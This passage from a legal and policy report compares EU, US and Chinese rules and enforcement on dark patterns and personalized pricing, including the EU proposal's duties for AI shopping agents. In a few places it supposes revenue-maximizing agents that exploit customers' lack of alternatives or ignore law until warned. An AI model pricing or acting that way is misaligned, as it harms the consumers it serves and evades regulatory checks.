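In cases the Commission handles itself, fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) attributes these fines to a separate reform of cross-border enforcement that the Commission proposed alongside the act. For national authorities in coordinated cases, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €500 million in those countries, the Commission's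 maximum would be €600 million, while a national maximum could be as low as €20 million.

### What the proposal requires of AI agents

The proposal's specific rules on AI agents mostly protect consumers from the shopping software they use. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would apply to businesses that offer consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can take actions with legal effect for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Such systems include a retailer's own shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops.

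On first use, the customer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts, or none. They could set criteria such as a maximum price, like the one that stopped the careful agent in the earlier ticket example.

A stricter rule applies when the provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent must then disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation, even if the customer has chosen full autonomy. Suppose an assistant earns a $2 commission on a $20 subscription and nothing on a $10 one. It could buy the $10 subscription without asking, but not the $20 one. Software can check this condition at the time of purchase if the provider records who pays it.

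Article 26 doesn't limit how much pressure a seller's agent may put on a customer. Article 10 and the general rules on unfair practices would still govern that. Article 27 would ease the duty to provide information when software acts on both sides of a sale. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services.

### The debate over the proposal

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the move to a regulation and the Commission's power to update the blacklist. Because the act also governs ordinary shops, they object that this power would cover only digital practices, and they call the act's title a misnomer. They leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough from AI agents and personalized prices.

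Commentators disagree about the new definition of vulnerability. Sibony and colleagues welcome it because it covers vulnerability caused by personal circumstances as well as by age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that being vulnerable would apparently no longer be enough. Companies can observe behavior, infer when someone is exhausted, lonely or under financial pressure, and adapt to it. Both readings have some basis, because the new wording is broader than the list in the 2005 directive, but its threshold of gravity could make it narrower than the Commission's guidance.

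Some members of the European Parliament question the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, quotes the Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose as saying that most people can be cheated online. If she is right, limiting personalized prices only for vulnerable consumers protects too few people. But extending the limit to everyone would also affect the discounts that let price-sensitive customers buy.

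EDRi mainly objects that the proposal leaves too much work to users. Companies would largely have to provide an off switch for addictive features, which under Article 17 could include certain AI interactions. The Commission considered but rejected having these features off by default, partly because it might disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of people who supported EU action preferred to opt in. The same objection applies to price notices, which help only customers who read them and have another seller to go to.

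In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, called for a general ban on dark patterns, limits on personalized pricing, and offers that are not personalized unless the customer asks. It also wanted to ease the burden of proof for consumers, who usually can't see how a company's algorithm works. The Commission's later proposal includes the general ban but limits personalized pricing only for minors and vulnerable consumers.

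Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies argued during the consultation that no new law was needed because existing EU law already addresses the harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). The trade association CCIA has called for better enforcement before new rules. The Commission agrees that enforcement is insufficient, but it also blames legal uncertainty and differences between national approaches, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*.

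The industry is partly right about dark patterns. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits them already, and the fines on Booking.com, Amazon and Epic Games support this. But those designs kept spreading while authorities proved unfairness case by case, which is the main argument for a blacklist. The industry's argument is weaker for personalized prices because the rule authorities have used requires only a notice. Stricter enforcement would mainly produce more notices and leave the prices unchanged.

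## What do the US tests say, and how have they been enforced?

US regulators have won large settlements over dark patterns, but no published US case appears to have penalized a seller for personalized pricing itself. Federal law has no special rule on personalized prices, so the FTC applies its general tests of unfairness and deception. These lead to a duty to tell customers that a price is personalized, much as in the EU. Several states have gone further and banned some personalized prices. Their main difficulty has been doing this without also banning discounts that people like.

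### Unfairness, deception and subscriptions

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial, unavoidable injury that its benefits don't outweigh. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1980, many small losses can add up to a substantial injury, so $8 losses might count under Section 5 even though they probably wouldn't under the EU's AI Act.

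A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions. An omission can also be deceptive. Neither test depends on the seller's intent, so the FTC can usually avoid the question of what knowledge to attribute to a pricing algorithm. But it must prove some knowledge when it seeks civil penalties for breaking a specific rule.

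A separate law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), covers online subscriptions. The seller must disclose all material terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In its proposed policy statement, the FTC warns that some undisclosed personalized prices may violate ROSCA as well as Section 5.

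That could greatly change how much money is at stake. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the FTC has not been able to go straight to court for refunds under Section 5 alone, and a first breach of Section 5 carries no civil penalty. Under ROSCA, the FTC can seek both refunds in court and civil penalties for a first breach. If courts agreed that personalization is a material term, a seller would risk far more by hiding it when selling a $20 subscription than when selling a $20 toaster.

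### Buttons, fees and cancellations

In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to refund $245 million. According to the FTC, the game's confusing buttons let players buy items with a single press, sometimes by accident while trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The FTC called both practices unfair.

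In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds over its Prime subscription, a total ten times the size of Epic's refunds. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent and then made them click at least six times, across four pages, to cancel. The settlement also required Amazon to add a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The refunds were meant for an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each.

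The grocery-delivery service Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds in December 2025. The FTC alleged that Instacart advertised free delivery while charging a mandatory service fee, hid the refund option from dissatisfied customers, and enrolled people in paid memberships after free trials without proper disclosure. The complaint did not cover Instacart showing different shoppers different prices for the same groceries, which outside testers had reported days earlier.

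These cases depend on facts that a company could have checked before launch, such as what a button does or when a fee appears. The FTC's suit against Uber, filed in April 2025, for example, alleges that some customers had to go through as many as 23 screens and take 32 actions to cancel a subscription. The FTC official Mufarrige cited the Uber case in a speech that also described the limits of the agency's aims: "we are not trying to second-guess consumers' preferences". That approach suits cases about hidden terms and obstructive menus. It offers little help to Bar-Gill's gym member, who understood the price and terms but overestimated how often they would go.

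Rules on specific designs would save the FTC from arguing each case from general principles. One such rule, in force since May 2025, covers fees for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Showing fees late in the purchase, which raised StubHub's revenue in its 2015 test, is now unlawful for those tickets. In April 2026, the FTC announced that StubHub was refunding $10 million in fees over deceptive ticket pricing. The same month, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) began a process that could lead to a rule on fees in online food delivery.

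In October 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required canceling a subscription to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court threw it out in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The law requires that analysis for any rule likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The court didn't hold that the cancellation requirement itself was unlawful, and in December 2025 the FTC invited comments on a petition to write the rule again. Meanwhile, the agency has to rely on ROSCA's vaguer requirement that sellers provide a "simple" way to stop the charges.

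### The FTC turns to personalized prices

The FTC began studying surveillance pricing in July 2024, when it ordered eight firms, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, to describe the pricing tools they offered to other companies. In January 2025, FTC staff published initial findings that the tools could use data as detailed as mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts. The staff relied on hypothetical examples and did not measure what customers lost. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented from the decision to release the findings so early. After becoming chair, Ferguson closed the public comment period more than two months ahead of schedule.

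The FTC returned to the subject under Ferguson on 19 August 2026, when it proposed its policy statement by a vote of 2–0. It argues that people who see a price on a shelf or a website reasonably assume that anyone else shopping there at that moment would see the same one, and that this assumption affects whether they look elsewhere. The FTC concludes that a seller misleads shoppers if it personalizes the price without telling them.

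The unfairness argument leads to the same result. Paying a higher price may be a substantial injury. Customers can't avoid it if they don't know about it, but those who do know could browse privately, correct false information about themselves or go to another shop. A seller can also deliver any benefits of personalization without keeping it secret. The FTC thus turns a test of effects into something close to a disclosure rule, because disclosure makes the injury avoidable.

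Like the EU's notices, this does little for customers who can't buy from another seller. The forty shoppers who see $20 might hide their data next time, but they couldn't get the subscription for $10 today. The FTC declines to say whether a fully disclosed personalized price can still be unfair.

The required notice is more demanding than the EU's. It should state that the price is personalized, on what basis, and using what types of data. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead customers. Saying that it reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on past purchases through the same account, would probably be enough if that were accurate and complete. Lenders already have a similar duty in consumer credit. When a credit report leads a lender to charge more, the lender must notify the customer, who can then check the report for errors.

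Besides the parent, the funeral-goer and the crime victim, the FTC's examples include a delivery customer who can't easily leave home and a passenger on the way to hospital with a life-threatening condition. In another example, a ride-sharing company charges a customer more because they have no competitor's app installed. The higher price there depends on a lack of alternatives rather than on personal misfortune, and a revenue-optimizing agent would find that kind of signal on its own.

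A test based on what customers expect can weaken as personalized pricing spreads. The FTC accepts that borrowers and insurance customers expect individual prices. If enough shops personalize prices and enough customers come to expect it, even for milk, an undisclosed personalized price would no longer contradict what they believe. The unfairness argument would be more durable, because a customer who suspects that a price is personalized may still be unable to find out how.

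The statement also wouldn't bind anyone, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of an existing law in each case. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the FTC could use a formal rule to recover money, but not this statement. DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026) gives 25 September as the extended deadline for comments.

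The House Oversight Committee (2026) welcomed the proposal in a letter to Ferguson and asked for a briefing to help with its own inquiry. The FTC issued its orders to nine companies in October. Smalley names Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target among the recipients, and reports that the questions also cover whether companies use personal data to pay some workers less.

### From notices to bans in the states

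New York was the first state to require a notice. *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a seller whose algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Personal data means any data that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device. Ride-sharing companies may use location to calculate a fare from distance and time without giving notice, but a fare that depended on the phone's battery level would need one. The New York City Council has cited a whistleblower's account that a ride-sharing app charged more when batteries were low.

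The act exempts insurers, financial institutions and lower prices for existing subscribers. The notice it requires is less informative than the one the FTC proposes, because it omits what kind of data the seller used and what the algorithm was estimating. An agent that displayed New York's notice beside every personalized price could comply with the state's law and still, in the FTC's view, deceive customers.

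Connecticut's SB 4, signed on 27 May 2026, requires a notice only when personal data increased the price. It also bans surveillance pricing by delivery services and by retailers of physical goods. According to Technology Law, the ban covers customized prices based on data from technologies such as device tracking, location tools, sensors and biometric monitoring. It exempts loyalty programs, discounts for broad groups such as teachers, and price differences due to supply, demand or delivery distance.

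An online subscription isn't a physical good, so only Connecticut's notice rule would apply to the seller in the running example. The list of technologies may also fail to cover a sales agent that learns what customers will pay by asking them questions, since it needs no sensor or location tool. A court would have to decide whether recording their answers counts as tracking them.

Maryland's HB 895 bans personalized price increases on some food. New Jersey followed on 23 July 2026, when Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the Fair Price Protection Act. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls it one of the strongest bans in the country. Seattle adopted a ban in October.

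### New York's move from disclosure to prohibition

New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to replace the notice with a ban, the One Fair Price Act. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it and had done neither by 13 November, according to Smalley. Supporters fear she might sign it only with amendments that weaken it. On 12 November, the New York City Council passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5. A council bill becomes law if the mayor signs it or lets 30 days pass without a veto, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has praised this bill.

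| | State act of 2025 | One Fair Price Act | New York City bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 10 November 2025 | Awaiting the governor's decision in mid-November 2026 | Council approved it on 12 November 2026 |
| Main rule | Disclose prices that an algorithm sets with personal data | Don't use personal data to offer people different prices | Don't use personal data to offer people different prices |
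| Personalized discounts | Need a notice, except for existing subscribers | Four kinds allowed, with published criteria | Allowed if legitimate and transparent |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation, after a chance to stop | $5,000 for the first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profits if greater | $1,000 per violation |

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar sellers from setting prices for goods through surveillance pricing, advertising such prices, or collecting or selling personal data for that purpose. The clause on setting prices mentions only goods, but the definition of surveillance pricing also includes services, so a court might have to decide whether a streaming company may set a personalized price that it may not advertise.

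A discount based on personal data would be lawful only if it fell into one of four categories:

- a loyalty-program discount that every member receives;
- a discount for a broad group, such as veterans or teachers, whose members identify themselves voluntarily;
- a discount based only on what the customer has bought from that seller before;
- on an online marketplace, a discount based only on what the customer has bought from the same independent merchant.

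The seller would have to publish the criteria in advance and give the discount to everyone who met them. The bill also drops the 2025 act's exception for existing subscribers. A retention agent for a coffee-delivery service could offer half price to everyone who had ordered for two years, but could not reserve it for the customers who sounded most likely to leave.

To offer a discount, a seller would also need to have openly offered the reference price to the public for a substantial and recent period, so an agent couldn't invent a price of $40 and present $20 as a discount. Prices that change more than once in 24 hours would need a notice explaining how often they change and why, even if they are the same for everyone.

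The two state measures would give a revenue-maximizing agent very different incentives. Under the 2025 act, the attorney general must first send a letter describing the violation and setting a deadline to fix it. Only a seller that continues after the deadline risks the $1,000 penalty, so an agent that counted only the act's own fines would have no reason to comply before a letter arrived. Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* notes that the state might also sue under its other consumer laws, which could make waiting riskier.

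The One Fair Price Act has no such warning step. For the earlier $10 overcharge, with a one in 200 chance of being caught, its maximum penalties would raise the expected cost from $5 to $25 for a first violation and $100 for each later one, which is more than the company gains by overcharging. The city's maximum penalty would leave the expected cost at $5. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that the city could impose that penalty for every unlawful transaction, but this doesn't help if the authorities detect very few of them.

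### The dispute over discounts

In May 2026, Colorado's legislature passed HB 26-1210, a ban that covered wages as well as prices. Governor Polis vetoed it, partly because it might have prevented sellers from offering genuine discounts. As Technology Law explains, a lower price for one customer means another pays more for the same thing. Lawmakers must therefore either list the differences they consider acceptable, as New York's bill does, or restrict only increases, as Maryland does. Restricting increases is simpler to administer, but it depends on a standard price that the seller chooses.

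The Business Council of New York State (2026), a business lobby, objects that the state bill would prohibit a coffee chain's rewards program from giving members different challenges. In its example, the program offers a customer 100 bonus stars for buying three lattes in a week, and an algorithm has chosen the drink, the number and the deadline based on the customer's past orders.

It is probably right about challenges that an algorithm tailors to each person, at least if the stars count as a discount. But the chain could still publish one rule for everyone, such as 100 stars for anyone who bought five lattes last month and buys three this week. Replying to such objections, the bill's sponsor, quoted by the New York State Senate (2026), says the bill preserves common loyalty and promotional discounts as long as sellers offer them fairly and disclose the criteria. Jake would lose an offer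 based on how little it takes to make him buy another latte, which isn't necessarily generous.

Both sides can be right, depending on the market. In the original market of the running example, a ban on personalized prices protects shoppers' $400 surplus, as the sponsors would hope. In the reversed market, the ban costs shoppers the $300 they would have gained from the noisy signal, which is Polis's concern. None of the laws requires anyone to find out which kind of market a seller is in.

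The exceptions can also permit the same harm. Suppose the sixty low payers in the original market, and no one else, are students. The seller could set a public price of $20 and offer students half price, using only the data they volunteer. Revenue would be $1,400 and consumer surplus zero, exactly as under perfect personalization, and the state bill would allow it. Lawmakers may reasonably prefer the student discount for its openness and privacy, since customers can see the rule and don't have to give up their browsing history to benefit from it, but shoppers would pay the same prices either way.

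The privacy group EPIC testified for New York City's bill to ban surveillance pricing and, in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, urges the mayor to sign it. Uber opposed the bill. Tissera's (2026) *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* reports that Menin, the council's speaker and the bill's sponsor, rejected the company's arguments.

ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All* reported that the California Assembly had passed a bill on personalized pricing, but the bill, AB 2564, ran out of time before becoming law.

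### Free speech, inquiries and class actions

New York could not enforce its notice requirement until it had defeated a constitutional challenge. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, argued that making shops display the notice violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the case in October 2025. States have considerable freedom to require factual, uncontroversial statements in commerce, and the judge found that the notice was such a statement, even if customers might take it as a warning.

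Bans on pricing software face similar challenges. *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted*, by Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, describes RealPage's suit against one such ban. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords, and the New York law bars such recommendations when they draw on other landlords' data. The state agreed not to enforce the law against RealPage or its customers until the court ruled on a request to block it. A ban on personalized prices may be easier to defend, because courts usually treat setting a price as conduct, not speech. The One Fair Price Act's separate ban on advertising such prices is more open to challenge on speech grounds.

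State attorneys general have so far mostly sought information. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to Instacart on 8 January 2026 to ask about reports that shoppers saw substantially different prices, according to the law firm Duane Morris. That month, California's attorney general began investigating several businesses under the state's existing privacy law. The inquiry focuses on "purpose limitation", which restricts companies' use of data they collected for another purpose, according to the law firm Proskauer. If California succeeds, it will have restricted the use of data in pricing without passing a new law. For example, a shop that collected an address for delivery might be unable to use it to estimate what the customer would pay.

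Private lawyers have also started to bring class actions over pricing. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a growing number of them, and Technology Law reports that they rely on state wiretapping and consumer-protection laws. California's wiretapping law, for instance, allows $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, so customers have to show that a company intercepted their communications, but not what they would have paid otherwise. Such cases could become expensive for sellers without establishing which prices are fair.

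Target's 2022 settlement is probably the closest any US case has come to penalizing a personalized price. Smalley reports that Target paid $5 million after several California district attorneys sued over prices that changed with the customer's location. Kim describes an investigation in which Target's app priced the same 55-inch television at $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its parking lot. California had no law against personalized pricing, and because Target settled, no court decided whether a shopper's location was an unfair reason to charge $100 more.

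## What do the Chinese tests say, and how have they been enforced?

Chinese law has gone further than EU or US federal law in comparing what different customers pay. Since 2021, sellers that use personal data to make automated decisions may not impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms between people. Newer rules forbid charging customers different prices under equal conditions without their knowledge. Regulators have fined platforms billions of yuan for other conduct, but no published penalty appears to be based on proof that a seller charged someone more because of their data.

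### Charging the regulars more

The popular Chinese name for the practice is 大数据杀熟, "big data killing the familiar", which draws on older slang for cheating people who trust you. Cheng (2026), in *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds*, writes that the online version often targets frequent or repeat users. A seller might expect these customers to compare prices less often than newcomers do.

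A typical complaint appears in Chongqing Evening News's *黄金会员比普通会员贵211元 APP订酒店遭遇大数据杀熟* (2024). A reporter used two accounts on one travel app to look up the same resort hotel room for the same night. The app showed a price of 2,910 yuan on the gold-member account and 2,699 yuan on the ordinary one. Customer service said new users got a discount, but the price breakdown didn't show one.

Platforms also offer explanations that don't involve personal data. One told Xinmin Evening News (2024) that its hotel rooms come from several agents with different costs, and that the price jumps when the cheapest agent sells out.

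### The rules in order of adoption

| In force | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | E-Commerce Law, Article 18 | A seller that personalizes search results must also offer results that ignore the customer's personal characteristics |
| November 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | No unreasonable differential treatment in price or other trading conditions through automated decisions |
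| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms, Article 21 | No such treatment by algorithms that use customers' preferences or trading habits |
| July 2024 | Regulations on the consumer protection law, Article 9 | No different prices for the same product under equal trading conditions without the consumer's knowledge |
| April 2026 (issued 9 December 2025) | Rules on platform pricing | No different prices for the same product under equal conditions; sellers must publish their rules for differential pricing |
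| February 2026 (issued 18 December 2025) | Measures on platform rules | No use of data, algorithms or platform rules to charge different prices under equal conditions |

Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law covers what customers see but doesn't regulate the prices they pay. An agent that put a $20 subscription at the top of the page for forty shoppers would also have to offer them a neutral list, but it could charge $20 on both lists. The maximum fine is 500,000 yuan, or roughly $74,000.

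Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies to the price itself. The law scholars Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025) call its first paragraph the central clause against unfair personalized pricing. The article requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair. A serious violation can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the company's turnover.

"Other trading conditions" can include quality. In November 2026 the China Consumers Association criticized sellers who charge everyone the same price but send some customers worse goods, a practice that a rule comparing only prices would not cover. According to Hangzhou Net's *中消协：网购“AB货”同价不同质 公平交易不容“欺生凌弱”* (2026), some sellers pick out remote rural customers, who find it hard to return things. The association argues that using profiles this way violates both Article 24 and the 2022 algorithm rules.

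The 2024 regulations drop the word "unreasonable" and add a condition about the customer's knowledge. If the forty shoppers who see $20 know that others pay $10, the seller has probably satisfied Article 9. The seller might still violate Article 24, because disclosing an unreasonable price difference doesn't make it reasonable.

Provincial lawmakers have since copied the knowledge condition. Guangdong's regulation, which Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) describes, bars online sellers from secretly using data on willingness to pay, ability to pay, preferences or habits to set different prices under equal conditions. If no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can fine a seller up to ten times its illegal gains, or up to 500,000 yuan if it made none. The ban applies only when the consumer doesn't know about the practice, although the newspaper concludes that it covers all price differences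 under equal conditions. Chongqing's version has the same condition and covers displaying different prices as well as setting them, according to Hualong Net (2026).

The national pricing rules date from December 2025 and run for five years from 10 April 2026 (Allen & Gledhill, *China's new internet platform pricing rules*, 2026). They apply to platforms and to the merchants that sell on them. According to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, one of their aims is the publication of rules for dynamic and differential pricing, which would make little sense if every price difference were illegal.

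Several Chinese rules also deal with manipulative interfaces. The E-Commerce Law forbids adding extra products to an order by default. Since 2021, sellers have had to remind customers five days before a subscription renews automatically. A program can check whether a reminder was sent more easily than whether a price is reasonable, and the reminder is meant for people who forget what they are paying for.

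### Equal conditions and reasonable differences

The phrase 同等交易条件, "equal trading conditions", recurs in the newer Chinese texts. English accounts of the 2026 rules differ on how strict it is. PolicyCN's *Beijing releases new rules to regulate internet platform pricing behaviour* uses "identical conditions", while Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* uses "similar conditions". No two purchases are identical in every respect, so a seller could escape the stricter version by pointing to any small difference.

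The fullest official explanation is in the antitrust guidelines for online platforms that the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission issued in February 2021. Under Article 17, which covers differential treatment, two customers are in the same condition if they don't differ in anything that materially affects the deal, such as its security, cost and duration, their credit, or the stage of trade. Differences in their private information, purchase history, preferences or habits don't count.

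In the running example, the subscription costs nothing to supply, and the shoppers who see $20 differ from those who see $10 only in how much they would pay. Under this test they are in the same condition, so the seller needs a justification for the price difference. If the seller sold furniture instead, and delivery to one village cost $3 more, the conditions would differ and it could charge that village the extra $3.

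The guidelines accept several justifications:

- different terms that match customers' actual needs and follow proper trade customs;
- offers for new users within a reasonable period;
- random transactions under fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory platform rules.

A lottery that gave every shopper a one in ten chance of a half-price subscription would qualify as random, but one that gave better odds to shoppers who seemed likely to leave probably wouldn't, because the odds would depend on a prediction about each person.

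The exception for new users is awkward because the popular name for the practice refers to charging regulars more than newcomers. A seller could charge newcomers $10 and everyone else $20, and defend this as a promotion. The travel app gave essentially this defense for quoting the gold member 211 yuan more. The guidelines don't specify how many weeks or months are reasonable.

These guidelines interpret the Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids unjustified differential treatment only by companies that dominate a market. The law presumes that a company is dominant once its market share reaches half. A small shop falls outside this ban but must still obey the Personal Information Protection Law and the consumer rules, which have no such threshold. A court hearing a consumer case could use the guidelines' definition of equal conditions but doesn't have to.

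### What happened in court

In the best-known lawsuit, a customer surnamed Hu sued Ctrip, Trip.com Group's travel platform. Hu, a top-tier member, paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room and then found that the hotel's own rate was 1,377.63 yuan. Hu won in a district court in Shaoxing in July 2021, and an appeal court upheld the decision in January 2022. Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022) puts the total award at 6,045.48 yuan. That is the 1,511.37 yuan difference plus three times that amount in damages.

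According to Caixin, Ctrip lost because it hadn't told the customer that a third-party agent was selling the room. The agent's markup could explain the whole price difference, and a new customer who chose the same offer might have paid just as much. The judgment is therefore good authority on hidden resellers, but it does little to show that an algorithm charged the customer more for being loyal. The case still became famous as a victory over "big data killing the familiar". OECD's *Ctrip Penalized for AI-Driven Price Discrimination Against Loyal Customer* (2021), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes it that way and adds that the first court ordered Ctrip to revise its data practices.

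Customers who sue over personalized pricing usually lose. In 2019, courts in Changsha ruled against a user of the food-delivery platform Meituan who had paid a higher delivery fee than someone who ordered the same meal from the same restaurant to the same address. The orders were minutes apart, and the courts accepted that the fee changed with demand. To win, the customer would have needed a second order placed at the same moment, or access to Meituan's pricing records.

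Wen and Zhu say successful consumer claims are extremely rare. The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect after the Changsha case, requires a company that has infringed someone's rights to prove it was not at fault. This helps customers only after they have shown that personal data affected the price. Chinese courts have published far fewer judgments online since 2021, so the public record may omit both wins and losses.

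Wen and Zhu also describe a newer form of the practice, in which sellers show everyone the same list price but keep regular customers out of promotions.

### Campaigns and the algorithm register

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, addressed coupons in a campaign it ran with three other agencies from November 2024 to February 2025. Platforms had to explain how customers could get coupons and how many were available. They also had to give the true reason when a customer failed to get one, instead of a message such as "you came too late". If an agent withheld a coupon because the customer would probably buy anyway, the platform would have to give that as the reason.

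The campaign notice also forbade using characteristics such as age, occupation or spending level to price the same product differently. This rule restricts the use of data and makes no exception for reasonable price differences, so read literally it would ban discounts for pensioners. The agencies published their expectations of platforms but didn't list companies that had overcharged particular customers, so outsiders can't tell how much the campaign changed.

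The 2022 algorithm rules also created a public register. A provider whose recommendation service can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file its algorithm with the state within ten working days of launch. That wording suits news feeds and social media better than pricing software, but the first list of 30 algorithms, published in August 2022, included some from shopping and delivery platforms.

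A filing names the provider, the product and the type of algorithm, and includes a self-assessment report. The types include personalized recommendation, ranking, search and dispatch, but not pricing. The public sees only a short description of how the algorithm works, where the company uses it and for what purpose. Someone reading the register might learn that a shop uses past purchases to choose which products to show, but not what objective the software maximizes, how much weight it gives to loyalty or what prices it has charged. The regulator also receives the self-assessment report, but the company writes it.

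### The market regulator and Trip.com

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces most of the rules on prices. In 2025, its system handled 41,000 pricing cases and collected 2.48 billion yuan in fines and confiscated gains (Zhao, 2026, *2025年全国共查办各类价格违法案件4.1万件*). Zhao gives no separate figure for personalized prices.

The day before the new pricing rules took effect in April 2026, SAMR and two other agencies announced that they had met with platforms about compliance. CCPIT's *China prepares for new online platform price rules* (2026) reports that the agencies had found problems at some of the platforms. The year's largest published enforcement actions were about other issues.

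| 2026 | Companies | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Seven e-commerce platforms, including Pinduoduo and Meituan | Let unlicensed food sellers trade | 3.597 billion yuan in fines and confiscated gains |
| First half | Huolala, a freight platform | Used an algorithm to push down truck drivers' rates | Stopped; cut its average commission from about 11% to 9% |
| June | Seven train-ticket sellers, including Ctrip | Promoted paid services misleadingly; steered users to buy longer journeys than they needed | Told to correct the practices |
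| July | Trip.com | Imposed exclusivity and lowest-price terms on hotels | 5.179 billion yuan in fines and confiscated gains |

The first two rows come from Beijing News, and its account of SAMR's work in the first half of the year includes no case on personalized prices. The action against ticket sellers, described in a DoNews column, is the closest of the four to a dark-pattern case. It ended in a meeting and a list of corrections, without a fine.

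The Trip.com case began with complaints from hotels. Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026) reports that SAMR opened its investigation in January 2026 and announced the penalty on 25 July. SAMR confiscated 1.658 billion yuan, fined the company 3.521 billion yuan and ordered it to return a further 122 million yuan to hotels. Slaughter and May's *A Costly Trip* (2026) puts the total at about $770 million. The fine was 7.5% of Trip.com's turnover in China, the highest rate so far in a Chinese case about a platform abusing its dominance.

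Trip.com required some hotels to work with it exclusively and others to match or beat the prices they offered elsewhere. Its software monitored rival platforms and lowered hotels' prices for all customers without the hotels' consent. The company argued that this benefited consumers, but SAMR replied that short-term prices alone don't measure consumer welfare.

SAMR didn't find that Trip.com had personalized prices, although commentators often present the penalty as punishment for overcharging loyal customers. According to the company's stock-exchange announcement, reproduced by the investment platform Webull, SAMR found violations of Article 22(4) and (5) of the Anti-Monopoly Law, which cover restrictions on whom a business may deal with and unreasonable conditions. Article 22(6) bans differential treatment and could have applied to Trip.com, whose market share was above 50%.

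The case does show that the regulator can examine pricing software. According to Slaughter and May, SAMR went through more than 10,000 gigabytes of data, read the company's code and consulted technical experts. It confiscated the commission on bookings where the software had cut the hotel's price, but confiscated nothing for the exclusivity terms because it couldn't tell which bookings they had caused. A case about personalized prices would raise a similar problem, since the illegal gain depends on what each customer would otherwise have paid.

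Three days after the penalty, Shanghai's consumer council demanded that Ctrip also deal with personalized prices. According to *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价* (听风译码, 2026), the council believes Ctrip charges more to loyal customers who need to travel and care little about price. It wanted a rebuilt pricing algorithm, transparent prices, triple compensation paid in advance, and checks on prices across borders. The commentary's main example is a room in Japan that cost 7,000 yuan on Ctrip and 4,000 at the hotel's front desk. Because this compares two sales channels rather than two customers, it can't show that Ctrip used anyone's data.

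Trip.com published nineteen corrective measures, which National Business Daily reprinted in full. In one of them, the company promises to prevent "big data killing the familiar", but that measure doesn't mention an audit, a test or anyone outside the company who would check.

November's Singles' Day sale, China's biggest online shopping event, was the first under the new pricing rules. People's Daily Overseas Edition reports that large platforms replaced complicated spending thresholds with direct discounts on single items. SAMR had told the platforms beforehand to look for sellers that raised prices just before discounting them. Simple discounts make it easier for two customers to compare what they paid, but a platform can still send one of them an extra coupon.

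On 2 December, SAMR set out its antitrust priorities for China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Phoenix Finance lists lowest-price agreements, exclusivity and collusion through algorithms among the practices SAMR named, but not personalized pricing.

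## Can rules about data and prices be computed?

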